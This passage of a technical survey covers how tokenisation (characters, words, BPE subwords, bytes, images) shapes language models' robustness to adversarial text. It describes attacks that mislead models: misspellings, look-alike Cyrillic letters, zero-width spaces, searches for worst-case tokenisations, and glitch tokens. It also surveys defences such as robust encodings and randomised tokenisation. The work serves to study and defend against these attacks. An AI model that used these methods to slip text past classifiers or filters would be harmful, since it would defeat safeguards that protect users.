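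The hull's advantage over the box is less clear than the table suggests, because training with the box yields a certificate for most reviews, while the figures for the hull show only that two attacks failed. Huang and colleagues' experiment with typos showed that such figures can far exceed the accuracy on all permitted texts. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, a related paper from 2020, also trains on points from the hull but draws them at random, with a setting that controls how close they are to real words.

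Other certificates don't calculate bounds inside the network, so they can be used on deeper models. One of them, SAFER, replaces words at random. According to the 2022 paper on causal intervention, these replacements link many unrelated words, and SAFER gained some robustness while its accuracy on unaltered texts fell from 96% to 82%. The paper's own method certified 76.45% of IMDB reviews and 90.58% of Yelp reviews.

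## Characters, words, subwords or bytes as the unit

No substitution set contains a misspelling such as "gopd", but people still recognise "gopd film" as a favourable review. The model's input depends on whether a program splits the text into characters, words, subwords or bytes.

| Unit | Tokens for "good" | Tokens for "gopd" | What the misspelling costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | good | the unknown-word token | All information about the word |
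| Character, combined into one vector per word | g, o, o, d | g, o, p, d | The vector that training gave "good" |
| Subword | good | g, o, p, d | The embedding of "good" and the old number of tokens |
| Byte | 103, 111, 111, 100 | 103, 111, 112, 100 | One position in four |

### Words missing from the vocabulary

Suppose the toy matrix has a sixth row for the unknown-word token, with the embedding (0, 0). "Gopd film" then scores -0.4, and the model classifies it as negative. A reader would still take the review as favourable, so this is an adversarial example, unlike any of the single-word swaps in the toy model.

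The attacker doesn't need a gradient, because all misspellings have the same vector. A 71-word review therefore offers only 71 different ways to misspell a single word, and the attacker can test each one. Misspelling a word can only erase it, so if the model's answer stays the same under every erasure the attacker is willing to make, no choice of letters will change it. Erasing "film", for instance, raises the toy score to 2.5.

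*Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (Wang, Wang et al., 2019) observes that an altered word may be missing from the dictionary, so its vector is unknown and the L∞ distance is hard to calculate. If a model gives all unknown words the same vector, the distance can be calculated, but it doesn't reflect how the word was edited. In the toy model, "gopd" and "xqzv" are both 1.12 away from "good" under L2.

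### Vectors built from characters

The news classifier that Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked builds each word's vector from its characters instead of looking it up in a table. Its pattern detectors span six characters, so one changed letter in a short word can affect any detector that matched the word.

To find out where altered words end up, Ebrahimi and colleagues compared these vectors by cosine similarity and listed the nearest words.

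| Original | Altered | Nearest words |
|---|---|---|
| past | pas!t | pasturing, pasture, pastor, Task |
| talk | taln | tall, tale, tales, talent |
| Alps | llps | lips, laps, legs, slips |
| you | yoTu | Tutu, Hutu, Turku, Futurum |
| actor | actr | act, acting, actress, acts |
| lowered | owered | powered, empowered, owed, overpowered |

In the network's vectors, "pas!t" is closer to "pasturing" than to "past". The network has learned that words sharing groups of letters often share meaning, which is true of "act" and "acting" but not of "taln" and "tall". However, Ebrahimi and colleagues listed only altered words whose original was no longer among the five nearest neighbours, and they don't report how often that happens.

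Ebrahimi and colleagues explain this by arguing that character models fill the embedding space more densely. A word model maps every misspelling to the same point, while a character model gives each its own. With an alphabet of 70 characters, a four-letter word has 4 × 69 = 276 single-character swaps, so the attacker can choose among 276 vectors instead of one, some of which may lie in a harmful direction. The explanation is plausible, but they did not measure the density or try misspellings on their word-level model.

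Byte models go one step further and drop the word vectors. ByT5, a transformer, gives each byte its own embedding, and later layers have to assemble the words. Misspelling "good" as "gopd" changes one position in the input, and swapping two neighbouring letters changes two. An extra letter shifts the bytes after it but leaves them intact. These edits therefore lose little information at the input, but the encoding doesn't guarantee that later layers will give "gopd" a representation close to that of "good".

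### Byte-pair encoding

Most current language models use subword tokenisers, and the most common algorithm for building one is byte-pair encoding (BPE). BPE starts with single bytes, finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a collection of text, and adds the merged pair to the vocabulary. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the desired size. Merges normally don't cross spaces.

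Suppose the collection contains "good" six times, "film" three times, "food" twice, and "fool", "file" and "fit" once each. The first six merges are:

| Merge | Occurrences of the pair | New token |
|---|---|---|
| o + o | 9 | oo |
| oo + d | 8 | ood |
| g + ood | 6 | good |
| f + i | 5 | fi |
| fi + l | 4 | fil |
| fil + m | 3 | film |

To encode new text, the program splits it into bytes and applies the merges in the same order. "Good" and "film" become one token each. "Gopd" contains none of the merged pairs, so it stays as four letters. "Filn" becomes "fil" and "n", and "goood" becomes "g", "oo", "o" and "d". No word is unknown, because the vocabulary includes all 256 bytes. A program can also recover the exact string from the tokens.

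When misspelling "good" as "gopd" splits it into the tokens "g, o, p, d", the model loses the embedding it learned for the word. The extra tokens also shift everything that follows to a new position. Sequences of different lengths are usually compared by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. Going from "good" to "g, o, p, d" takes one replacement and three insertions, a distance of 4, while deleting "good" altogether is a distance of only 1.

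Subword tokenisation complicates the gradient attack on one-hot vectors. The gradient estimates how the loss changes when one token replaces another at the same position, but changing one letter in "good" can replace one token with four. An attacker can still swap whole tokens, but the tokeniser may not reproduce the chosen sequence. If the search produces "fil" followed by "m", the resulting text is "film", which the tokeniser encodes as a single token. The attacker therefore has to write out each candidate as text and tokenise it again before computing its loss.

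Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured the effect on real models by either replacing each character at random with probability ε or deleting each word with probability ε. At the same ε, character noise produced 4 to 10 times as much edit distance between token sequences as word deletion did. Part of this gap arises because character noise gives each letter its own chance of changing, so an ε of 0.1 damages about 41% of five-letter words, while deletion at the same ε removes only 10% of words.

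Nine models that turn sentences into vectors lost quality roughly in proportion to

score(ε)/score(0) = e^(-kε),

where the score measures how well the vectors' similarities agree with human ratings. For deleted words, k lay between 1.41 and 1.57 in all nine models. For character noise it ranged from 5.68 to 8.70. At an ε of 0.1, this formula leaves about 86% of the original score after word deletion and between 42% and 57% after character noise.

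Tao and colleagues attribute the wider range to differences between tokenisers, which break the same damaged word into different pieces. Models that share a tokeniser differed much less from one another under character noise, and a character-level model was robust even after the same training. Responses to character noise also varied more than responses to deleted words among 18 generative models, but the difference was smaller. The number of changed tokens isn't the only factor, since removing a word that carries meaning changed the sentence vector more than respelling one did at equal edit distance.

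### Fourteen models that differ only in their tokenisers

Published models differ in size and training data, among other things, so the tokeniser's effect is hard to isolate. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 14 models with the same architecture, data sources and initial parameters, but gave each a different existing tokeniser. Each model has about a billion parameters, excluding embeddings, and they trained each one on 100 billion tokens of English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi.

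The main test consists of 40 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, in five languages. Native speakers wrote altered versions with typing errors, missing accents, unusual spacing and similar changes. Altıntaş and colleagues report the relative drop in accuracy,

(accuracy on the originals - accuracy on the altered versions) / accuracy on the originals,

so a fall from 80% to 60% counts as 0.25. The names in the table refer to tokenisers, not to the well-known models that use them.

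| Tokeniser | Vocabulary | Tokens per English word | Spelling and grammar errors, English | Noise, English | Noise, other languages | Styled letters | All categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByT5 (bytes) | 259 | 4.40 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| TokenMonster | 32,000 | 1.75 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| mBERT | 110,000 | 1.15 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.2 | 128,256 | 1.26 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
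| XGLM | 256,008 | 1.23 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Average of all 14 | – | – | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

"Noise" covers typing errors, scanning errors, wrong spacing and look-alike characters. It can change how text is split into subwords. After a spacing error in the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" ("day count"), the Llama-3.2 tokeniser produced "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı", where "ns" straddles the original word boundary. In a byte model, the same error only moves or removes one byte.

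The byte model had the smallest drop for English spelling and grammar errors, but elsewhere it had little or no lead. For English noise it was close to the average, and three subword tokenisers did better. TokenMonster, whose vocabulary was made only from English text, had the best overall result. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect it helps that TokenMonster treats "hello" the same with or without a space before it, while many tokenisers have separate tokens for the two.

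TokenMonster's model was also less accurate on the original questions, which makes it look slightly more robust than it is. With four answer options, guessing gets 25% right. A model that falls from 90% to guessing loses 0.72 of its accuracy, but one that falls from 70% loses only 0.64.

More parameters didn't help much. Models with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, all using the Llama-3.2 tokeniser, had average drops of 0.26, 0.26 and 0.22. The exception was noise, where model size did make a difference.

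None of these alterations was chosen to mislead a particular model, so the results don't show how byte models would fare against an attacker. On the character-level news classifier, random changes did far less harm than changes guided by the gradient. A byte model gives a white-box attacker the same kind of gradient. The attacker can choose from 256 values at every position, and there is no re-tokenising to undo a swap. Some byte sequences are not valid characters, though, which still limits the attacker.

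### The price of using bytes

ByT5, the byte-level tokeniser in the TokSuite experiment, uses 4.40 tokens for an average English word and 7.72 for a Farsi one, while the other 13 tokenisers use between 1.14 and 1.75 for English. An input limit of 4,096 tokens therefore holds about 930 English words with ByT5 and about 3,250 with the Llama-3.2 tokeniser. In the experiment, 100 billion tokens amounted to 100 gigabytes of text for ByT5 and between 216 and 477 gigabytes for the others. A control experiment with equal amounts of text confirmed the differences in robustness.

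*Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) states that byte-level models "consistently struggle" to match subword models in training efficiency and in performance on later tasks. But ByT5's developers, cited by Altıntaş and colleagues, found that bytes could match or beat subwords on a range of tasks. Both can be true if the byte model gets more computation to reach the same quality. Some newer models are designed to reduce that computation by learning to group bytes into longer units inside the network. TokSuite excludes these models because their tokenisation can't be separated from their architecture.

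### Look-alike and invisible characters

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, contains many characters that look the same or nearly the same, such as the Latin "o" and the Cyrillic "о". In UTF-8, the usual way to store Unicode text, the Latin letter takes one byte (111) and the Cyrillic letter takes two (208 and 190). If an attacker replaces one "o" in "good" with the Cyrillic letter, a reader notices nothing, but a word model will probably return the unknown token. The toy BPE tokeniser finds no "oo" to merge and returns five single bytes, the same five that a byte model receives.

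Invisible characters work similarly. A zero-width space takes up no room on the screen but adds three bytes to the file. If one is inserted after the "l" in "film", the tokeniser can't merge "fil" with "m", and the inserted character adds at least one token of its own. Two of the 14 tokenisers in TokSuite, those of mBERT and XGLM, remove such characters or convert them to standard ones. Most of the others have tokens for them. In one test with zero-width characters, ByT5's accuracy rose by a relative 11%, but the test had so few questions that this may be chance.

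Styled letters did more damage than anything else in TokSuite, with an average drop of 0.53. Unicode has separate characters for bold, circled and other decorative letters, which people use on social media to format plain text. Encoding the text as bytes gave no protection. Each letter in Unicode's bold mathematical alphabet takes four bytes, so "good" in this style is 16 bytes long, and it has no byte in common with the plain word.

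XGLM's drop was only 0.11, while every other tokeniser's was between 0.51 and 0.61. Its tokeniser first applies a standard conversion called NFKC, which replaces many decorative characters with ordinary ones. This sometimes discards information that matters, such as when "10²" becomes "102". NFKC also doesn't protect against the Cyrillic "о", because Unicode treats it as a separate letter from the Latin "o". TokSuite's summary results combine look-alike letters with typing errors and other noise, for an average drop of 0.15 in English, so they don't isolate the effect of look-alike letters.

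### One string, many tokenisations

The tokens can change even when the string stays the same. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, give the example of "revolution" and a vocabulary with all single letters plus "re", "ol", "ution" and "revolution". The canonical tokenisation is the single token "revolution", but "re, v, ol, ution" and the ten separate letters spell the same word. This vocabulary allows nine tokenisations: the whole word, and 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 others that either use or split each of the three shorter pieces. A text with ten such words has 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible tokenisations.

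Tokenising the same text differently doesn't change its correct answer. But a model normally trains only on canonical tokenisations and may respond differently to the others. Steger and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-1b, a language model with a billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions about letters, such as which of four words contains the most b's. They then tested it on tokenisations drawn at random, with every possible tokenisation equally likely.

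| Tokenisation during fine-tuning | Splits per token | Accuracy, canonical | Change on random tokenisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical only | 0 | 94.0% | -29.8 points |
| StochasTok | 0.1 | 94.8% | -11.7 points |
| StochasTok | 0.5 | 94.8% | -0.5 points |
| Uniform-K | 0.1 | 93.8% | -4.8 points |
| Uniform-K | 0.5 | 96.2% | -0.6 points |

StochasTok, an earlier method, picks a token at random, splits it into two tokens from the vocabulary and repeats. It can't produce every tokenisation. For example, if "re", "vol" and "ution" are tokens but "revol" and "volution" are not, no series of two-way splits leads from "revolution" to "re, vol, ution". Uniform-K, which Steger and colleagues introduce, draws with equal probability from all tokenisations at a chosen edit distance from the canonical one. Both methods removed most of the loss without lowering accuracy on ordinary input by more than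 0.2 points, and neither slows the finished model.

An attacker would look for the worst tokenisation instead of drawing one at random. The search in this experiment starts from the canonical tokenisation and maximises

(score of the best wrong answer) - (score of the right answer).

At each step, the search tests every tokenisation that introduces exactly two new tokens, for instance by splitting one token in two or moving the boundary between two neighbours. It keeps the best one and stops when none brings further improvement. Without changing the text, the search reduced the canonically trained model's accuracy from 94% to 6.1%. After training with Uniform-K, accuracy under the same search was 69.6%.

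Steger and colleagues also derive an upper limit on how far a simplified one-layer transformer's output can move. The limit grows with the size of the model's weights and with √k, where k is the permitted edit distance, so quadrupling k doubles the limit. The formula contains no term for the tokenisations used in training, so training on varied tokenisations can lower the limit only by changing the weights. The experiments are better evidence than this limit that such training helps.

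### A more favourable result

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached a much more reassuring conclusion in *Broken Tokens?*. They tested three instruction-tuned models (trained further on examples of instructions and good responses) on 20 benchmarks. In one condition they split the text randomly into finer tokens than the canonical tokenisation uses, and in the other they split it into characters.

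| Model | Performance kept, random tokenisation | Performance kept, single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Unusual tokenisations sometimes improved accuracy. The Llama tokeniser groups digits in threes from the left, so 8492079913 becomes 849, 207, 991 and 3. When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right instead, as thousands separators do, accuracy on ten-digit sums rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

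Zheng and colleagues trace the robustness to instruction tuning. Models without it produced garbled text when the input consisted of single characters, with spellings such as "Yoou" and "haviin". Yet the untuned Llama model repeated strangely tokenised words correctly 90.8% of the time, compared with 92.0% for the tuned one. Both performed close to chance at telling an oddly tokenised word from a misspelled one. They conclude that both kinds of model recognise the words but treat them as misspelled. A model trained only to continue text goes on in the same garbled style, while a tuned one has learned to answer in good prose whatever the question looks like. Consistent with this, a small model they tuned without markers separating instruction from response did not become robust.

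Several differences between the two studies could explain the gap. Steger and colleagues used a smaller model and fine-tuned it on a narrow set of canonical examples, which may have taught it shortcuts tied to particular tokens. They also asked about letters. A model can understand "baby" from unfamiliar pieces and still miscount its b's if it learned how many b's belong to the token "baby".

Another experiment by Steger and colleagues supports this reading. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, with no instruction tuning or other fine-tuning, ten solved examples followed by a question. Tokenising the question randomly lowered the model's accuracy by 13.6 points on the letter task but by only 1.9 to 7.4 points on six tests of general knowledge and common sense. It kept 86% to 98% of its accuracy on those six tests, much like the instruction-tuned Llama model in the other study. Instruction tuning therefore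 seems to matter much less for choosing the right answer from a list than for writing fluent answers.

The two studies also differ in how they measure robustness. Zheng and colleagues averaged over random tokenisations and did not search for harmful ones. Steger and colleagues' canonically trained model still answered about 64% of questions correctly on random tokenisations, but only 6.1% when an attacker chose them. High average performance is therefore weak evidence of safety against an attacker who can choose the tokenisation.

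### Who can choose the tokenisation

Few attackers can choose how their text is split into tokens. A chat service takes a string and runs the tokeniser itself, which always produces the canonical sequence. To submit "revolution" as "re, v, ol, ution", an attacker must find a service that accepts token numbers or run the model on their own computer. If they run the model themselves, training it to resist the attack adds little protection, as with attacks that move embeddings.

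An attacker who can submit only text has to change the string to imitate a non-canonical tokenisation. A zero-width space after "re" in "revolution" forces a boundary there, but it adds a token that a filter can remove. Misspellings also force boundaries, but they change the letters. Training on varied tokenisations might make a model more robust to these edits too, since it learns to process words split into fragments. The experiments above don't settle this, because they tested unaltered strings.

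Developers can choose the tokenisation freely. They can vary it during training, as Steger and colleagues did, or switch to one that works better for a particular task, as in the arithmetic test.

### Tokens that training rarely reaches

Splitting a word into pieces can also cause problems because the model may have rarely seen those pieces in training. Training updates a token's embedding mainly when the token occurs in the input, which depends on the tokeniser.

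The small BPE example shows how a common letter can end up as a rare token. The tokenizer keeps "good" and "film" whole, but splits "food" into "f" and "ood", "fool" into "f", "oo" and "l", "file" into "fil" and "e", and "fit" into "fi" and "t". The letter "g" occurs six times in the text, but always inside "good", so the token "g" never appears. Neither do the tokens "o", "d" and "p". A model trained on this text would never adjust the embeddings of these four tokens, so misspelling "good" as "gopd" replaces one well-trained embedding with four that still hold their random starting values.

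Real collections are far larger and include initials, abbreviations and rare words, so every letter gets some training as a separate token. Other tokens may get almost none, especially when developers build the tokeniser from one collection of text and train the model on another. A username that appears thousands of times in the first can get its own token but hardly appear in the second. The best-known case is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username with its own token in GPT-2's vocabulary, which GPT-3 reused. When users asked versions of GPT-3 to repeat the name, the models answered with unrelated words. *GlitchMiner* searches for tokens of this kind.

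The TokSuite models probably also contain many such rows. Some of their tokenisers cover a hundred languages or more, but the models were trained on only five, so tokens for other scripts could have appeared in the training data only by accident.

Many training methods use weight decay, which shrinks all parameters slightly at each step. With TokSuite's settings, an unused row would shrink to less than 1% of its original length, if the decay applies to the embedding matrix. Its token would then have hardly any effect on the input. Without weight decay, an unused row keeps its initial values. In the toy model, a leftover row of (0.3, -0.9) would contribute -2.4 to the score, so adding its token to "good film" would lower the score from 2.1 to -0.3 and flip the answer, even though the token has no connection with bad reviews.

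Some models use the same matrix to read tokens and to predict them. A token absent from the training data then still receives a gradient, because the model learns not to predict it. Let h be the vector from which the model predicts the next token, and p(c) the probability it gives to an absent token c. The gradient of the loss for that token's row is p(c)h, so each training step moves the row a little in the direction opposite to h. The rows of all absent tokens move in the same directions and tend to become alike. The model can then barely distinguish these tokens, even though they stand for different strings.

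The row for the unknown-word token can also go untrained. This happens when developers put every word of the training texts into the vocabulary, because the token then never occurs during training. The first misspelling that a user or an attacker types selects this untrained row. In the review classifier of Papernot and colleagues, the token occurs often in training, so its row is well trained.

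## Encodings that give altered words the same vector

Word-level models give every misspelling of "good" the vector of the unknown-word token, which erases the word. An encoding could instead give "gopd" the vector of "good" itself. Write α for the encoding and g for the model that reads its output. Then

if α(x) = α(x′), it follows that g(α(x)) = g(α(x′)),

because g receives the same input both times. This holds for a network of any size, whereas certificates based on interval bounds become useless in deep ones.

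The drawback is that g can't distinguish x from x′ even when it should. Feature hashing has the same drawback, but the designer of this kind of encoding chooses which words share a code instead of leaving it to chance. The harm depends on the task. Giving "good" and "great" the same code does little harm to a model that sorts reviews into positive and negative, but it removes useful information from a model that predicts the number of stars.

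### Recognising the words first

The most direct approach is to correct the spelling before the text reaches the classifier. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) does this with a small network that predicts the intended word at each position. The network represents a word by a one-hot vector for its first character, another for its last, and counts of each character in between, so "film" and "flim" have the same representation. An LSTM then processes the sentence in both directions, so neighbouring words help determine which candidate is chosen.

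The recogniser learned from film reviews with random typos and can return 10,000 different words. For rare or unfamiliar strings it often returns the unknown-word token instead, and Pruthi and colleagues compared three ways to handle this:

- Pass-through hands the string to the classifier unchanged.
- The neutral-word method replaces it with "a", which is about equally common in positive and negative reviews.
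- The background method asks another recogniser, trained on more reviews and with a vocabulary of 78,470 words.

A recogniser that makes few errors can still leave an attacker many options. Pruthi and colleagues measure this as the recogniser's sensitivity:

sensitivity = average over texts of (distinct inputs the classifier can receive) / (permitted edits).

Suppose an attacker can edit a word in 100 ways, and the recogniser restores the word in 95 cases and returns the unknown-word token in five. With pass-through, a subword model can receive the original word or any of the five unrecognised edits, so the sensitivity is 6%. With the neutral word, it can receive only the original word or "a", so the sensitivity is 2%. The recogniser fails equally often in both cases, but with the neutral word the attacker can only get the word replaced with "a".

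Sensitivities are comparable only for the same type of edit. A five-letter word allows just two swaps of neighbouring internal letters, so even a recogniser that corrects both has a sensitivity of 50%.

The table shows results for BERT on short film reviews. The attacker could insert, delete, swap or replace letters inside words of at least four letters, but could not change the first or last letter.

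| Placed in front of BERT | Word errors | Sensitivity | Accuracy, no attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Existing spell-checker | 11.2% | – | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Recogniser, pass-through | 10.2% | 30.3% | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Recogniser, background | 6.9% | 14.7% | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Recogniser, neutral word | 10.6% | 11.3% | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

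The background method made the fewest errors, but the neutral word gave slightly more protection, which fits its lower sensitivity. Adversarial training without a recogniser hardly helped, leaving accuracy at 47.0% after one edit. The neutral word can reduce accuracy on tasks where names matter. In a paraphrase detection test, it lowered BERT's accuracy on unaltered text from 89% to 84% because it also replaced correctly spelled names.

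In the same experiment, one edit without a defence in place lowered accuracy by 20.6 percentage points for a word-level LSTM, 37.7 for a character-level LSTM and 44.5 for BERT, which reads subwords. These results fit Ebrahimi and colleagues' argument that character models are easy to attack because they give the attacker more distinct inputs to choose from.

### Clustering words that share typos

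A recogniser offers no guarantee, since some untested typo might still produce a harmful word. In *Robust Encodings*, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) designed an encoding that lets a program check every permitted typo. The attacker may make one edit in each word: insert a lowercase letter, delete or replace a letter, or swap two neighbouring letters. The word's first and last letters must stay the same. Under these rules, the four-word sentence "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 permitted versions.

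The encoding divides 100,000 common words into clusters and then treats each string in a text as follows:

1. If the string is one of the 100,000 words, it gets its cluster's code.
2. If it isn't, but could be a typo of one or more of them, it gets the code of the most frequent one.
3. Any other string gets a single code for unknown strings.

A cluster's code is its most frequent word, so the encoded text is still a sequence of words that a fine-tuned BERT can process. The same clusters work for every task.

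A typo can't change a word's code if all words that share a typo are in the same cluster. This rule also groups some words that have no typo in common. "At" and "abet" can both become "aet", and "abet" and "about" can both become "abot", so "at" and "about" must share a code with "abet". Jones and colleagues call these clusters connected components, after the term for a group of linked points in a graph.

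Their other method tolerates some changes of code in order to keep frequent words apart. It balances two quantities, where ρ(w) is the frequency of word w:

- Stability is -Σ ρ(w)n(w), where n(w) is the number of codes that w and its typos can have. It is highest, at -1, when every word has only one.
- Fidelity is -Σ ρ(w)‖v(w) - μ(w)‖₂², where v(w) is the word's one-hot vector and μ(w) is the average one-hot vector of its cluster, weighted by frequency. It is highest, at 0, when every word has its own cluster.

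The program starts with each word in its own cluster. It repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger most increases γ × fidelity + (1 - γ) × stability, and stops when no merger would increase that sum. Jones and colleagues set γ to 0.3.

For example, suppose the vocabulary consists of "at", "about" and "abet", with frequencies of 60%, 35% and 5%.

| Clusters | Stability | Fidelity | Weighted sum |
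|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate words | -1.10 | 0 | -0.770 |
| "At" alone, "about" with "abet" | -1.05 | -0.088 | -0.761 |
| All three together | -1.00 | -0.515 | -0.855 |

With separate clusters, "abet" can reach three codes and the other words one each, which gives 0.60 + 0.35 + 3 × 0.05 = 1.10. Merging the rare "abet" with "about" reduces fidelity only a little, because "about" dominates the cluster's average. Merging "at" and "about" would reduce it much more and would only protect against typos of a rare word, so the middle row is the best.

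### Exact robust accuracy

The short film reviews in SST-2 have about 10⁹⁷ permitted versions on average, far too many to test. But the model receives only codes, and many versions share the same ones. If one word in a review can map to two codes, another to three, and the rest to only one each, then all the permitted versions produce just six inputs, and a program can run the model on all six. For 66% of the SST-2 reviews, every permitted version produces the same input, so a single run is enough.

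Jones and colleagues averaged results over six language tasks. For comparison, they put Pruthi and colleagues' recogniser in front of BERT and had it substitute a neutral word for any word it couldn't recognise.

| System | No attack | Search for harmful typos | Every permitted typo |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | 6.6% | – |
| BERT, random typos added in training | 83.1% | 12.2% | – |
| Word recogniser and BERT | 78.2% | 35.3% | – |
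| Connected components and BERT | 72.7% | 70.6% | 70.0% |
| Balanced clusters and BERT | 76.1% | 73.4% | 71.3% |

The recogniser does much worse here than in its developers' tests, where the attacker could edit only one or two words. The gap between it and the balanced clusters is probably wider than the table shows, because the search tried only a small sample of typos for each word.

BERT scored 10.1 points lower on unaltered text with the balanced clusters. The drop was 6.3 points for detecting duplicate questions but 15.5 for the sentence-pair task MNLI, where a single word can determine the answer.

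The trade-off is milder when the attacker may only reorder the internal letters of each word. Encoding a word as its first letter, its internal letters in alphabetical order and its last letter then gives every permitted version the same code. "Form" and "from" also share a code, but few other common pairs do. With this encoding, accuracy was 81.4% both with and without an attack, while a search for harmful reorderings reduced ordinary BERT's accuracy to 15.7%.

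All these guarantees cover only the listed edits. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) tested the word recogniser and the robust encodings with an attack called Charmer. When the attacker could ignore the defences' rules, such as the rule against changing first and last letters, the attack succeeded every time against both. Dropping a single rule, which presumably restricted the attacker to lowercase English letters, raised the success rate against robust encodings from 0.96% to 98.09%. This is probably because a string such as "g#od" isn't a permitted typo of any word, so it gets the code for unknown strings. The attacker can therefore erase any word.

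A longer list of permitted edits would cover such attacks but also join more words. For example, "good" and "bad" can't be in the same connected component while the first letter is fixed. If it may change, "good" can become "god", and both "god" and "bad" can become "gad", which puts "good" and "bad" in the same component. The balanced method could keep them apart, but some typos would then change a word's code.

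### One code for a cluster of synonyms

The same principle can protect against word replacements. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, replace each word with a representative of its group of synonyms and then train the classifier on the encoded texts. The program goes through the vocabulary from the most to the least frequent word and skips words that already have a code. For each remaining word:

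1. It finds up to ten nearest neighbours within an L2 distance of 0.5, using counter-fitted GloVe vectors.
2. If any of these neighbours has a code, the word takes the code of the nearest one that does. Otherwise, the word becomes its own code.
3. Any neighbours still without a code get the same code as the word.

In the toy vocabulary, which is not counter-fitted, "good" and "bad" get the same code because both are within 0.5 of "fine". "Good film" and "bad film" therefore become identical, while "great" keeps a separate code. Changing which word comes first changes only the name of the shared code. Counter-fitting makes such mergers less likely but can't rule them out.

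The method can also give different codes to words with similar meanings. Suppose that four words form a chain in which only adjacent words are within 0.5 of each other, and the two end words are the most frequent. Each middle word gets the code of the end word beside it, so the two middle words have different codes even though each is a permitted replacement for the other. No encoding can avoid both problems. Because sharing a code is transitive, an encoding must either give the whole chain one code, including the dissimilar end words, or give two adjacent words different codes.

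Wang and colleagues tested the method on IMDB film reviews with three synonym attacks, including the genetic attack and PWWS. The table shows the accuracy on unaltered reviews, then the lowest accuracy under any of the three attacks.

| Model | Ordinary training | Training with interval bounds | Synonym encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 88.7%, 4.4% | 78.6%, 71.5% | 86.8%, 66.4% |
| LSTM | 87.3%, 2.2% | 79.5%, 69.0% | 86.8%, 72.2% |
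| BERT | 92.3%, 24.5% | – | 89.5%, 89.3% |

Synonym encoding reduces accuracy on unaltered reviews much less than training with interval bounds does, and it works with BERT. But its accuracy under attack was measured on 200 reviews per model, with three search methods that could have missed successful attacks.

Wang and colleagues argue that merging words does little harm because replacing a tenth of the words in news stories with random ones lowered a CNN's accuracy by only 2.4%. This is weak evidence, because a news story contains many clues to its topic and random replacements will usually miss some of them. The small drop in accuracy on unaltered texts is more convincing, at least for classifying whole documents. Question answering might depend on distinctions between words that don't matter for classifying topics.

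The attacks were also at a disadvantage because their synonym sets came from the same counter-fitted vectors as the codes. Other sources suggest very different replacements. In an example from *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022), the candidates for "on" include "toward", "circa" and "into" from counter-fitted GloVe vectors, but "following", "completed" and "scheduled" when BERT fills in the blank. An attacker using BERT would therefore find many words outside the original word's cluster. Most of these candidates aren't synonyms of "on", so the attacker would need to discard those that change the meaning.

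### Text as an image

People can read "good" with a Cyrillic "о" because they go by how the word looks, and a model can do the same. In *Robust Open-Vocabulary Translation from Visual Text Representations*, Salesky, Etter and Post (2021) built translation models that draw each source sentence as a greyscale image and cut it into overlapping vertical slices. A small convolutional layer and a linear projection turn each slice into a vector, so the model needs no vocabulary for its input and no input word is unknown.

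If the font draws two characters with exactly the same pixels, swapping them leaves every vector unchanged, so the model's output can't change. If the characters are only similar, the vectors are similar too, and the output tends to stay the same. This isn't guaranteed, because later layers may still respond differently, so only experiments can check it.

Salesky and colleagues compared their models with subword models under several random changes to the input text. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

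- Replacing Cyrillic letters in Russian text with Latin look-alikes had almost no effect on the visual model, even when it affected every letter that has a look-alike. The subword model's score fell towards 0.
- Adding vowel marks to Arabic text lowered the visual model's score by at most 4 points and the subword model's by up to 31.
- With shuffled letters inside German words, the visual model scored 25.9 and the subword model 1.9.
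- Replacing letters with digits, as in "h4nche" for the French "hanche", harmed both models. The visual model scored over 5 points higher with up to 30% of words affected, but its lead shrank as the share grew.

On unaltered text from seven languages, the visual models scored between 1.3 points lower and 1.5 points higher than the subword models. Their advantage was less consistent on naturally noisy text. On Reddit comments, the visual model scored 2.2 points higher than the subword model for German but no higher for French.

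*Language Modelling with Pixels* (Rust, Lotz and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to a general-purpose model called PIXEL. It divides the image of a text into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and learns by reconstructing missing squares. Its training text was nearly the same as BERT's. When look-alikes replaced ordinary letters, PIXEL still identified parts of speech with over 92% accuracy, while BERT's accuracy fell to 38%. Fine-tuning had included such replacements for both models. On a standard set of English tasks with unaltered text, PIXEL averaged 74.1 and BERT 80.0.

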